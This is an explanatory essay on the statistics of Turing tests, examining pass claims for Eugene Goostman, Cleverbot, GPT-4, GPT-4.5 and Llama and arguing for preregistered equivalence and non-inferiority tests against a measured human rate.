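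The 2008 contest was the final of that year's Loebner Prize, held at Reading. *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) describes 24 judges and five machines. Among the pairs of one human and one machine, the organisers hid control pairs of two humans or two machines. The Science 2.0 report *Machine almost passes the Turing test comes close to human communication* credits the winner with fooling 25% of its interrogators and quotes Warwick saying that two machines got "very close" to passing. *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009) reports that the winner, Elbot, deceived three judges. Three judges are 25% of twelve, which matches the twelve tests that Brother Jerome took in the same contest. If Elbot had deceived one more judge, its rate would have been 33%, above the 30% pass threshold.

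Eugene came second and, according to Shah, convinced one judge, a journalist from The Times. One out of twelve is 8%, and Discover's *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* puts Eugene's rate at about 10%. The 25% in the later record therefore looks like Elbot's score. It could be Eugene's if two more judges were unsure about it, since the organisers later counted unsure verdicts as successes. In Eugene's one success, the hidden human it was paired with was a woman who was not a native English speaker. A judge also took Elbot for human when it was paired with her. With so few conversations, one unusual witness can affect the ranking.

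Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* reports a score of 29% from a 2012 contest with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. To two decimal places, the score was 29.17%, which is not possible with 30 verdicts. With 30 or fewer verdicts, only 7 out of 24 gives that percentage.

The 24 probably combines Eugene's games beside a human with its games beside another machine. In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Machine Performance in Practical Turing Tests*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues report 60 games that paired a machine with a human, 30 that paired two machines, and 30 in which a judge questioned one machine alone. If the five machines had equal shares, each played twelve games beside a human, twelve beside another machine and six alone, which makes 24 paired games. Eugene's 29% therefore probably includes games in which the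 judge had no human to compare it with. In 2014 Eugene always appeared beside a human.

| Contest | Likely count for Eugene | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, later record | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| 2008, as reported at the time | 1 of 12 | 8% | 1% to 35% |
| 2012 | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| 2014 | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |

The Cochran–Armitage test, a standard test for a trend across groups, gives a p-value of about 0.6 for scores of 3 of 12, 7 of 24 and 10 of 30. A program that never improved would often produce a trend at least that strong, upward or downward. Its three scores would come out in rising order about one time in six. The organisers would have needed about 466 verdicts in each of two contests to detect a real rise from 25% to 33% with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

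If Eugene really fooled only one judge in 2008, the case for improvement is stronger, with a p-value between 0.10 and 0.13, depending on whether the test spaces the contests by year or equally. That is still weak evidence, and it would not show that the change was in the program. Warwick and Shah note that the same five machines took part in 2012 and 2014, but with different judges and hidden humans.

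The organisers' 2012 comparison of test formats is also weak evidence. Judges misclassified machines in 8 of the 60 games where the machine was paired with a human (13%) and in 7 of the 30 where it appeared alone (23%). Shah and colleagues concluded that the paired test was almost twice as hard for machines. They may well be right that it was harder, but if the formats were equally hard, a gap at least that large in either direction would still turn up about 23% of the time. Two of the seven misclassifications in the games with a machine alone were "unsure" verdicts, and without them the gap shrinks to 17% against 13%.

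Shah and colleagues gave only basic statistics because, they said, the transcripts were more informative and Turing had dismissed statistical surveys in a remark about a Gallup poll. But what Turing called absurd there was settling the question "Can machines think?" by polling people on what the words mean. He was not objecting to counting interrogators' mistakes, and his own forecast is about how often they make them.

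### Fixing the rules in advance

Every probability so far assumes that the organiser fixed the number of verdicts in advance. An organiser who checks the score along the way and stops when it is high enough gives the machine extra chances to pass. If a machine's true rate is 25%, its chance of scoring above 30% is 20% with a single check after 30 verdicts, but 35% if the organiser checks after 10, 20 and 30 and announces a pass the first time the score is above 30%. Repeating a contest until a machine passes also raises the chance of a pass. If Eugene's true rate had been 25% throughout, it would have had about a 60% chance of exceeding 30% in at least one of three contests with 12, 24 and 30 verdicts.

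An organiser can fix the number of verdicts beforehand and ignore the score until the end. When stopping early would save a lot of money, a *group sequential* design allows a set number of interim looks at the score but requires stronger evidence at each one, to keep the total chance of a false success at 5%. Warwick and Shah scheduled 30 games for every machine in 2014, and nothing suggests that they stopped early.

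*Preregistration* makes such commitments checkable. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the number of verdicts, the scoring rule, the statistical test and the grounds for excluding a conversation. Readers can then tell which analyses the researchers planned and which they chose after seeing the results. The University of Reading published part of such a plan, the 30% rule, four days before the 2014 contest began. A full plan would also have settled how to count "unsure" verdicts, on which Eugene's pass depended. In the 2016 obituary of Hugh Loebner, the sponsor of the prize, Shah mentions having many emails "making a plea not to use the 'unsure' score" in the 2014 tests, and says the media reaction proved the concern right.

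Preregistration still allows exploration. Giunti reports that Jones, Bergen and their collaborators tried 45 prompts, the written instructions that tell a language model how to behave, then tested the best one in a controlled experiment with preregistered hypotheses. If they had just reported that prompt's first score, luck would have inflated it. With 30 verdicts for each of 45 prompts, at least one would almost certainly score above 30% even if every prompt had a true fooling rate of 25%. Testing the chosen prompt on new conversations removes this bias, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

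## Choosing the rate to compare with

Even a very large test can leave it unclear whether a machine did well. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public two-party test online. Their best prompt for GPT-4 fooled judges in 49.7% of 855 games. If the games were independent, the 95% interval extends only about 3 points either side. Yet they called the result ambiguous, because 49.7% is far above 30%, almost exactly 50%, and far below 66%, how often judges in the same test called a human witness human.

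That last figure is the *human rate*, the share of verdicts on human witnesses that correctly judge them to be human. An organiser can compare a fooling rate with 30%, with 50%, with the human rate, or with the score of a program known to be weak. Using more judges would not have determined which of these GPT-4 had to reach.

### What each reference can tell

The 30% mark is easy to apply because it doesn't require human witnesses. But it doesn't account for how often judges call humans human, so a machine may score 30% both with judges who easily tell it from a human and with judges who barely can. The mark also no longer distinguishes between machines. In *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024), 102 judges assessed three GPT agents with unpleasant, neutral and pleasant personalities. The agents fooled between 52% and 64% of the judges, and the study counts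 all three as successful because each exceeded 30%. Only the pleasant agent, at 64%, scored significantly above 50%.

Jones and Bergen call 50% the more conventional benchmark, because judges who can't tell a machine from a human would do no better than chance. But they note that a machine could reach 50% by saying nothing and leaving the judges to guess.

Comparing a machine's rate with the human rate adjusts for the judges, because the same people, or people like them, produce both figures. The human rate is usually well below 100%. In *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game with more than 1.5 million players, people recognised human partners 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen expect the human rate to fall as machines improve, because judges who know that machines can write fluently will suspect more humans. An organiser therefore has to measure the human rate in each test rather than reuse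 an older figure.

The human rate also depends on how hard the human witnesses try. Some of the unpaid volunteers in the 2023 test pretended to be an AI for fun, which lowered the human rate and made it easier for a machine to match. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) addressed this in their three-party test by paying both the judge and the human witness a bonus if the judge identified the witnesses correctly. Their simpler two-party test had no human witnesses, so it produced no human rate to compare with the machine's score.

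One objection to using the human rate is that it's unfair to the machine, which has to deceive while the humans only have to be honest. Turing's game in which a man and a machine both pretend to be a woman avoids this, since both witnesses must deceive. But Jones and Bergen note that such a game hides from the judge that a witness may not be human, which might make the judge less suspicious. The objection matters somewhat if the score is supposed to measure intelligence, but it matters little if the question is whether people can tell machines from humans, because humans online don't have to deceive anyone either.

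A weak program's fooling rate shows how gullible the judges are. In Jones and Bergen's study, ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that follows simple rules, fooled judges in 22% of 171 games. If it had fooled them half the time, GPT-4's 49.7% would have been unimpressive. But beating a weak program is not enough to count as a pass, and the weak program's score can be hard to interpret. ELIZA scored slightly higher than GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, which reached 20% with its best prompt. Some judges thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

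### Why 50% belongs to the forced choice

Suppose that in a three-party test the judge must name exactly one witness as the human, and that the organiser assigns the two positions at random. Let w be the chance that the judge picks the machine. The chance of picking the human is then 1 − w. If the machine is indistinguishable from the human, swapping the two behind the screen changes nothing that the judge can see, so the judge must pick each of them equally often:

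w = 1 − w, so w = 50%

The argument works for any judge, however skilled or trusting.

In a two-party test, let f be the machine's fooling rate and h the human rate. If the machine is indistinguishable from a human, the same swap shows that f = h. But the interrogator judges each witness separately and can call both human, or neither, so f and h don't have to add up to 100%. If judges call 75% of humans human, they will also call an indistinguishable machine human 75% of the time, so a machine that scores 50% with them is well short of indistinguishable.

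Giunti reaches the same conclusion by looking at the judge's mistakes. In a forced choice, a judge who takes the machine for the human also takes the human for the machine, so f always equals 1 − h, and f can equal h only when both are 50%. In a two-party test these are separate mistakes, so the rate at which f and h are equal isn't fixed in advance.

Rahimov and colleagues overlook this difference when they argue that a machine's best possible score is 50%, and that a higher score shows a badly run experiment. They apply this to GPT-4's score of 54% in a two-party test, but humans scored 67% there. In a forced choice, a win rate clearly above 50% would mean that judges noticed a difference between the machine and the human and took it as a sign that the machine was human. Dull or careless human witnesses could cause that, but so could a machine that is better than most people at seeming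 human.

The format also changes how hard it is to reach 30%. In the signal detection model, a machine that wins 30% of forced choices has a d′ of 0.74. A machine that fools 30% of judges in a two-party test has a d′ of 1.05 if the judges aren't biased towards either answer. A machine in a two-party test can therefore be easier to tell from a human and still score 30%.

### Giunti's two criteria

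Giunti proposes one rule for both two-party and forced-choice tests. Under his *absolute criterion*, a machine passes if judges take it for human at least as often as they take a human for human (f ≥ h). In a forced choice, this means a win rate of at least 50%. His *relative criterion* measures how close a machine comes to that standard by dividing its rate by 50% in a forced choice, or by the human rate in a two-party test. For example, if judges in a two-party test take the machine for human 50% of the time and humans for human 75% of the time, the machine scores 50/75, or 0.67.

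He uses this ratio to argue that Turing's 30%, which is six tenths of the optimum, is an acceptable performance. He grants that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks this one is less arbitrary than it looks.

The ratio gives 30% a meaning that it lacks on its own, as a distance from full success, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be six tenths rather than five or eight. In a two-party test, the ratio also depends on how trusting the judges are. If the judges in the earlier example, whose ability stays at d′ = 1, lean towards "machine" (c = 0.5), they call 16% of machines and 50% of humans human, a ratio of 0.32. If they lean as far towards "human" (c = −0.5), they call 50% of machines and 84% of humans human, a ratio of 0.59. With c at −1, the ratio is 0.74. The same machine can therefore score about half of Giunti's six tenths or well above it, even though the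 judges are equally good at telling it from a human.

The absolute criterion doesn't have this problem, because f equals h only when d′ is zero, whichever way the judges lean.

### Accepting only indistinguishability

Some critics accept no pass mark short of indistinguishability. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, a response to the Eugene announcement, Harnad (2014) dismissed the 30% figure as a throwaway prediction. He wrote that a machine that really passed would have the verbal capacity of a real pen-pal, and that nobody could tell it from a person even over a lifetime. Harnad sees the test as a research programme for explaining the mind by building something that can do everything a mind can do. In his view, testing whether people can tell the result from a person matters only at the end, and fooling a percentage of judges for five minutes is no substitute for having that capacity.

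Shieber requires that judges making repeated forced choices do no better than chance. By his standard, a machine fails if judges correctly identify it 70% of the time. It gets no partial credit for fooling them 30% of the time, which is six tenths of the 50% expected by chance.

Harnad and Shieber are right to make equality with humans the pass mark, because it is the only one of these standards that nobody has to pick by taste. But a pass mark alone doesn't show how far a machine is from reaching it, and Harnad himself allows that success can come only by degrees. In the 2023 test, ELIZA and GPT-4 both fell short of the human rate, but GPT-4 came much closer. An organiser can use equality as the pass mark and still report the distance from it, preferably as d′, which depends less on the judges' tendency to favour one verdict than Giunti's ratio does.

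Strict indistinguishability also differs from Giunti's absolute criterion when a machine scores higher than humans. The machine would pass Giunti's criterion but fail strict indistinguishability, because judges can be consistently finding one witness more human than the other only if the two are distinguishable. A judge who learned that the machine usually seems more human could use that to identify it.

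### GPT-4 against four references

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a controlled follow-up to the 2023 test by the same researchers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the study is useful for seeing how much the choice of comparison rate matters, because it measured both a low and a high reference rate.

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned them at random to five groups. People in one group served as human witnesses and were told to convince the judge that they were human. The other four groups were judges, and each questioned one kind of witness: humans, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Each judge had one conversation of up to five minutes and then had to answer "human" or "AI". The prompt for the two GPT models described a terse young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes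 and didn't take the game very seriously. The software delayed the models' replies to imitate human typing.

After exclusions, 402 judges remained, about 100 for each kind of witness. They called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and the real humans 67%.

| Reference | GPT-4's 54% compared with it | p-value | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 points higher | below 0.001 | clear pass |
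| 50% | 4 points higher | 0.42 | no significant difference |
| Humans, 67% | 13 points lower | 0.054 | falls short, on borderline evidence |
| ELIZA, 22% | 32 points higher | below 0.001 | clearly better |

The researchers had preregistered that GPT-4 would pass if its rate was not significantly below 50% but ELIZA's was. ELIZA's failure would show that the test could detect a poor imitation. Both conditions were met, so they announced the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a two-party test.

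They apply the 50% threshold from forced-choice tests to a two-party test, and defend it as the point at which judges are no better than chance at identifying machines. But a judge who meets both humans and machines can be at chance on the machines and still tell the two apart overall, by identifying the humans correctly more than half the time. With equal numbers of humans and GPT-4s, judges with these rates would be correct about 57% of the time, which is a d′ of 0.35.

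The researchers had also predicted that humans would score higher than GPT-4, and they report a significant difference (p = 0.017). That fits poorly with a title that says people cannot distinguish the two. But the evidence for the difference is weaker than they report. The test statistics printed for GPT-4 against humans and against ELIZA match GPT-3.5's scores instead. Recalculating from the group sizes and GPT-4's score gives the p-value of 0.054 in the table, and a gap between humans and GPT-4 of anywhere from 0 to 27 points. The correction hardly matters for the comparison with ELIZA, which GPT-4 beat easily.

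The larger 2023 test found a similar gap, 49.7% against 66%, with a p-value below 0.001. The two tests used nearly the same prompts, so together they make it likely that judges in 2024 could still tell GPT-4 from a human slightly more often than chance.

### Cleverbot and the human at Guwahati

The 2011 festival in Guwahati also had a human reference. According to IOL's *A computer that's as clever as a human*, half of the volunteers chatted with Cleverbot and the other half with a human, while an audience followed all the conversations on large screens. Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the human scored 63.3%, so Cleverbot beat both 30% and 50% but fell 4 points short of the human.

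That gap is too small to show that the audience could tell them apart. Even if all 1,334 votes were independent and split equally between Cleverbot and the human, the p-value would be about 0.13. With only about 15 conversations for each, the result doesn't show that Cleverbot matched the human either. The human rate is also an unreliable reference, because IOL describes a single human typing the replies. A duller or livelier person could have moved that rate by much more than 4 points.

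It's also unclear what people were voting on. IOL reports that 59.3% "thought Cleverbot was human", but Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* describes ratings from 0 to 10 of how humanlike each conversation seemed, with anything above 5 counting as a pass. If that is right, 59.3% may be an average rating of 5.93. In that case, if everyone rated Cleverbot 6, it would score 60% even if nobody believed it was human.

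### The hidden humans of 2014

The Royal Society contest has a much better human rate to compare with, though the organisers didn't use it. In the marks Warwick and Shah published, judges called the human witness human in 23 of the 30 games (77%) and Eugene human in 6 (20%).

| | Judge called the human human | Judge did not call the human human |
|---|---|---|
| Judge called Eugene human | 4 | 2 |
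| Judge did not call Eugene human | 19 | 5 |

Because each judge marked both witnesses, the right comparison is within each game. *McNemar's test* does this by excluding the games in which the judge called both witnesses human or neither, since those games don't show a difference between the two. This leaves 21 games. The judge called only the human witness human in 19 of them, and called only Eugene human in the other two, which were judged by Judges 2 and 30.

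If judges could not tell Eugene from a human, each of these 21 games would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 2, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(21, 0) + C(21, 1) + C(21, 2)] / 2²¹ = 2 × 232 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0002

The judges could therefore tell Eugene from the humans, and this result doesn't depend on how one treats "unsure". If "unsure" counts as "human" for both witnesses, the split is 18 to 3 and the p-value is 0.0015. If the witness with the more human mark wins the game, as in the reconstructed forced choice, the humans win 20 games and Eugene 3, with a p-value of 0.0005. The evidence is this strong even though Eugene was the best of the five machines, and selecting the best tends to inflate its score.

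The same 30 games were too few to show whether Eugene's true rate was above the 30% pass mark, because its observed rate of 33% was only about 3 points higher. They were enough for the comparison with humans because Eugene's 20% under the stricter count was 57 points below the human rate. The 95% interval for that difference was roughly 35 to 79 points.

McNemar's test is simple to apply to a forced choice. The judge must label exactly one witness as human, so no games are set aside, and the test reduces to comparing the machine's win rate with 50%.

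Readers can compare machines that faced different judges by looking at each machine's score beside the human rate from its own test. For Eugene, the table counts only verdicts of "human". The figure for the bots in *Human or Not?* comes from Jones and Bergen's report that players recognised them 60% of the time.

| Test | Machine | Machine's rate | Human rate | Giunti's ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
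| Guwahati, 2011 | Cleverbot | 59% | 63% | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Royal Society, 2014 | Eugene | 20% | 77% | 0.26 | 1.57 |
| *Human or Not?* | several language models | 40% | 73% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Follow-up, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Follow-up, 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 0.33 | 1.22 |

By these figures, Eugene was easier to tell from a human than ELIZA was, although Eugene's judges could compare it with a human directly. Cleverbot's first place is a reason for caution about the method, because three years later, at the Royal Society, it fooled only 2 of 30 judges. Comparing with humans corrects for judges who tend to answer "human", but not for a human reference rate that may be based on one person or for votes that may have been ratings.

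Thirty judges are enough to detect a machine as easy to tell from a human as Eugene, but they would usually miss a more humanlike one. In a forced-choice test with 30 verdicts, a machine's win rate is significantly below 50% only if it wins nine or fewer. A machine with a true win rate of 40%, which judges correctly identify 60% of the time, would score that low in about 18% of contests. In the rest, the organiser would fail to detect a real difference between the machine and a human.

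## Showing that judges cannot tell machine from human

Some experimenters treat a failure to detect a difference as a pass, so a machine passes a forced-choice test if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Although this rule seems to require the machine to match a human, it puts the burden of proof on showing that judges can tell the two apart. With only a few judges, a machine can pass even if they identify it more often than chance, because the sample may be too small to show a significant difference.

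### An easier pass with fewer judges

The table shows how often two machines would pass under this rule, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Judges correctly identify one machine 60% of the time and the other 70% of the time, so their true win rates are 40% and 30%.

| Verdicts | Wins that count as a fail | Chance of passing, true rate 40% | Chance of passing, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
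| 10 | 1 or fewer | 95% | 85% |
| 30 | 9 or fewer | 82% | 41% |
| 100 | 39 or fewer | 54% | 2% |
| 300 | 132 or fewer | 7% | below 0.1% |

If a machine passes whenever its win rate is not significantly different from 50%, then a machine that lost all five games in a five-verdict test would pass. Judges who guessed would get all five right or all five wrong one time in sixteen, which is above the 5% limit for significance. The same rule would fail a machine that won 4,800 of 10,000 games, because that is significantly below 50%, though few people would care about a gap of two points.

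Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used this rule in a three-party test in Finnish, preregistering that ChatGPT 5.2 would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. They expected it to fail, because language models learn from much less Finnish than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the model, and 3 were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. They reported in the paper's subtitle that the model passed.

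If each undecided judge counts as half right, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 35% to 68%. Even if judges could identify the model 60% of the time, the model would pass a test of this size about three times in four. The result is good evidence against the researchers' prediction that Finnish would make the model easy to spot, but weak evidence that the model matched a human.

### Three claims and their tests

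To show that a machine does well, an organiser has to start from the assumption that it falls short, and the verdicts have to be strong enough to reject that assumption. What counts as falling short depends on the claim. The table gives three possible claims about the true win rate w in a forced-choice test.

| Claim | Meaning | Condition the verdicts must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | w is above 50% | (ŵ − 0.5)/SE > 1.645 |
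| Non-inferiority | w is less than δ below 50% | (ŵ − 0.5 + δ)/SE > 1.645 |
| Equivalence | w is within δ of 50% on either side | the non-inferiority condition, and (0.5 + δ − ŵ)/SE > 1.645 |

Here ŵ is the observed win rate, and SE is its standard error, which is close to 0.5/√n when w is near 50%. The *margin* δ is the largest departure from 50% that the organiser considers negligible. Each condition requires the observed rate to fall inside a boundary by more than 1.645 standard errors. If the true rate were exactly on that boundary, the observed rate would fall that far inside it by chance only 5% of the time.

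Statisticians call the equivalence procedure *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces it to pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and clears drugs. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original, within limits fixed in advance. The two tests don't need a correction like Bonferroni's, because researchers claim equivalence only if both succeed.

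An organiser can check all three claims with one 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side to match the 5% error allowed in each one-sided test. The machine is superior if the whole interval is above 50%, non-inferior if the whole interval is above 50% − δ, and equivalent if the whole interval is between 50% − δ and 50% + δ.

Suppose a machine wins 100 of 214 games, or 46.7%. The 90% interval runs from 41% to 52%, which establishes equivalence to a human within 10 points but not within 5. If the machine wins 15 of 30 games, in a contest the size of the Royal Society's, the interval runs from 35% to 65%, so even a perfect score of 50% would not establish equivalence within 10 points. Doing so requires at least 68 verdicts.

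For non-inferiority, the number of verdicts needed for 80% power, if the true win rate is 50%, is about

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

The same formula works for superiority if δ is the amount by which the true rate exceeds 50%. Equivalence takes more verdicts, because a machine at exactly 50% can miss on either side by bad luck. The 20% chance of missing splits into 10% on each side, and 10% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.282 standard errors, so the formula becomes

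n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

Both formulas assume independent verdicts.

| δ | Verdicts for superiority or non-inferiority | Verdicts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 39 | 54 |
| 15 points | 69 | 95 |
| 10 points | 155 | 214 |
| 5 points | 619 | 857 |
| 3 points | 1,718 | 2,380 |

The equivalence column is optimistic because it assumes judges cannot tell the machine from a human at all. If the true win rate is 45%, it is within 10 points of 50%, but a test with 214 verdicts would establish this only 43% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 619 verdicts, because the true rate is only 5 points from the edge of the margin.

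In a two-party test, the organiser has to compare the machine's fooling rate f with the human rate h, and sampling error affects both. The number of verdicts needed for each kind of witness is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [f(1 − f) + h(1 − h)] / δ²

In the 2024 test of GPT-4, judges identified humans as human 67% of the time. If they judged a machine to be human equally often, showing that the two rates are within 10 points of each other would take about 379 conversations with the machine and 379 with humans. The 2024 test had about 100 of each.

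Researchers make the same mistake outside Turing tests. Knopov and Shvai describe researchers who train a model two or three times with each of two methods, find no significant difference, and report that the methods perform equally well. In an earlier experiment of Knopov's with two training runs per method, the average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test did not show that the methods were equivalent within a margin of 0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing this. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

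### Justifying the margin

Whoever runs the test has to choose the margin δ, because no formula gives it. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a margin, ε, in its definition of the test. An imitator matches the original if a judge, who is equally likely to meet either one, identifies which it met with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. This is a non-inferiority claim, because a judge who is right less than half the time doesn't count against the imitator. The definition doesn't give a value for ε.

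The choice of ε also depends on the format. In that two-party setup, the judge's accuracy is 1/2 + (h − f)/2, where h is the human rate and f is the fooling rate. An ε of 10 points in accuracy therefore allows the fooling rate to be up to 20 points below the human rate. An organiser who borrows a margin from another study should check whether it applies to accuracy or to the fooling rate.

One way to justify a margin is to consider how useful the judges' remaining ability would be in practice. With a margin of 10 points, judges who see 100 pairs might get 60 right instead of the 50 expected from guessing. That would be of little use to a website that relied on its users to notice bots. A scientist replacing human volunteers with simulated ones might need a smaller margin, because even a slight difference between simulated and human writing could affect the results.

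The margin has to be much smaller than the shortfall from 50% of a machine that everybody agrees is a poor imitation of a human, such as ELIZA. In the three-party study described below, ELIZA won 23% of its games, 27 points short of 50%, so a 27-point margin would count it as equal to a human. A 10-point margin is a little over a third of that size.

An organiser could also set the margin by measuring how much groups of people differ from each other, instead of choosing it by taste. Judges could compare two humans from different groups, such as students and pensioners, and say which seemed more human. If they picked the students 55% of the time, requiring a machine to stay within 2 points of 50% would be hard to justify. This method would take many extra games.

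Using Turing's 30% as the pass mark in a forced-choice test amounts to a non-inferiority claim with a margin of 20 points. If judges could not distinguish the machine from a human, about 39 verdicts would be enough to establish that claim. But a machine could also pass when judges identify it correctly almost 70% of the time, and that difference is hard to call unimportant.

A small budget is a reason to run a smaller test or make a weaker claim, but it doesn't justify a wide margin. The organiser also has to fix the margin before seeing the verdicts, since almost any result establishes equivalence within some margin.

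The choice between a non-inferiority test and an equivalence test should depend on the purpose of the Turing test. If the worry is that machines can pass as people, a machine that seems more human than most people is at least as worrying as one that seems equally human, so a non-inferiority test is enough. If the machine is supposed to stand in for typical people, seeming too human is also a defect, so the organiser needs an equivalence test.

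### GPT-4.5 and Llama against humans

The best-known recent claim of a pass comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The main models they tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both since superseded.

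They ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then replicated it with 158 workers on Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge messaged a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human.

Over their four rounds, judges met one machine from each of four groups: GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, Llama with the same prompt, both models without a persona, and two weak comparisons, ELIZA and the older GPT-4o without a persona. The software chose at random between the two machines in each of the last two groups. The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The prompt without a persona told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it background information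 such as recent news.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. They then preregistered their hypotheses and tested them in new games. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's wins, with 90% Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Machine | Undergraduates | 90% interval | Prolific | 90% interval |
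|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 61% to 76% | 111 of 147 (76%) | 69% to 81% |
| Llama, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 38% to 53% | 90 of 139 (65%) | 58% to 71% |
| Llama, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18% to 37% | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% to 57% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 20% to 38% | 32 of 76 (42%) | 33% to 52% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 12% to 28% | 20 of 73 (27%) | 20% to 37% |
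| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 10% to 27% | 18 of 71 (25%) | 18% to 35% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona meets the superiority condition in both populations. Its lowest plausible win rate is 61% among undergraduates and 69% on Prolific. If its true rate were 50%, it would be very unlikely to win this often in either group, even allowing for the twelve results in the table. Giunti, citing the preprint, writes that if others confirm these results, they are the first to show experimentally that a machine meets his absolute criterion.

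GPT-4.5's success doesn't show that it was indistinguishable from a human. Jones and Bergen write that a machine is indistinguishable from a person if its win rate in a three-party test is 50%. GPT-4.5's rate was well above that, so the judges noticed a difference but misread it.

Llama with the persona was also superior on Prolific, but its 49 wins in 108 games against the undergraduates are harder to interpret. As the preregistered hypothesis predicted, judges were not significantly better than chance. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.08 for this comparison, but their test statistic of −0.961 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, which makes the evidence that judges could beat chance even weaker.

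But this weak evidence of a difference doesn't show that undergraduates couldn't tell Llama from a human. The 90% interval extends down to 38%, so the result doesn't establish equivalence, or even non-inferiority, within 10 points. Undergraduates may have been able to identify Llama 60% of the time. Even if Llama had been indistinguishable, 108 verdicts would have established equivalence within 10 points only a little more than a third of the time.

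The "not significantly below 50%" rule is lenient. GPT-4.5 without a persona passes on Prolific with 32 wins in 76 games, or 42%, because that is not significantly below 50% (p = 0.09). Llama without a persona also passes there, with 33 of 70. Among the undergraduates, both were significantly below 50%. In their abstract, Jones and Bergen claim success only for suitably prompted models, but the rule doesn't exclude these two on Prolific.

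None of the twelve results establishes equivalence within 10 points, because no interval in the table lies entirely between 40% and 60%. The study does give strong evidence that some machines were better than the human witnesses at seeming human and that others were worse.

### Averages near 50%

UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, combines Llama's two groups into a win rate of 56% and calls it "statistically indistinguishable" from the humans. The combined count is 139 of 247, with a 90% interval from 51% to 61%. This interval excludes 50%, and it extends above 60%, so the data don't establish equivalence within 10 points.

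The average also combines two populations with different results. Undergraduates picked Llama as the human in 45% of games and Prolific workers in 65%, a difference that would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand studies. The announcement suggests that undergraduates did better in general because they had more in common with the human witnesses, such as knowledge of the campus, and could ask about it, which may explain the difference here.

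The Finnish test may contain a similar split. Segersven and Henttonen asked judges to explain their choice after every question. When judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, often because they assumed colloquial Finnish came from a human. They were right more often than wrong when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories or tastes, or for known habits and limits of language models. These differences nearly cancelled out overall, with 66 correct choices, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

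If a machine is indistinguishable from a human, its win rate is 50% with every group of judges and every kind of question. An overall rate of 50% is therefore necessary for indistinguishability but not sufficient. An organiser who expects judges to differ can plan an equivalence test for each group, which requires more verdicts. With two groups, each test needs about 214 verdicts to have 80% power for a 10-point margin.

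### ELIZA as a check on the test

Jones and Bergen recognise the problem with null results. They write that evaluating their main claim "involves confirming the null hypothesis", and they give two replies.

One reply is the ELIZA check, which the 2024 test also included. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both populations, so the test could detect at least one poor imitation.

However, the check only shows that the test can detect a difference as large as ELIZA's, which was 32 points among the undergraduates and 23 on Prolific. With 108 verdicts, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a machine with a true win rate of 40% about 40% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 45% nearly 80% of the time.

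ELIZA is also so weak that a tiny study can meet the check. With 20 verdicts per machine, ELIZA, with a true rate of 23%, would score significantly below 50% about 70% of the time, but a machine with a true rate of 40% would do so only 13% of the time. An organiser could therefore run a very small test, report that ELIZA failed, and still let a mediocre machine pass easily.

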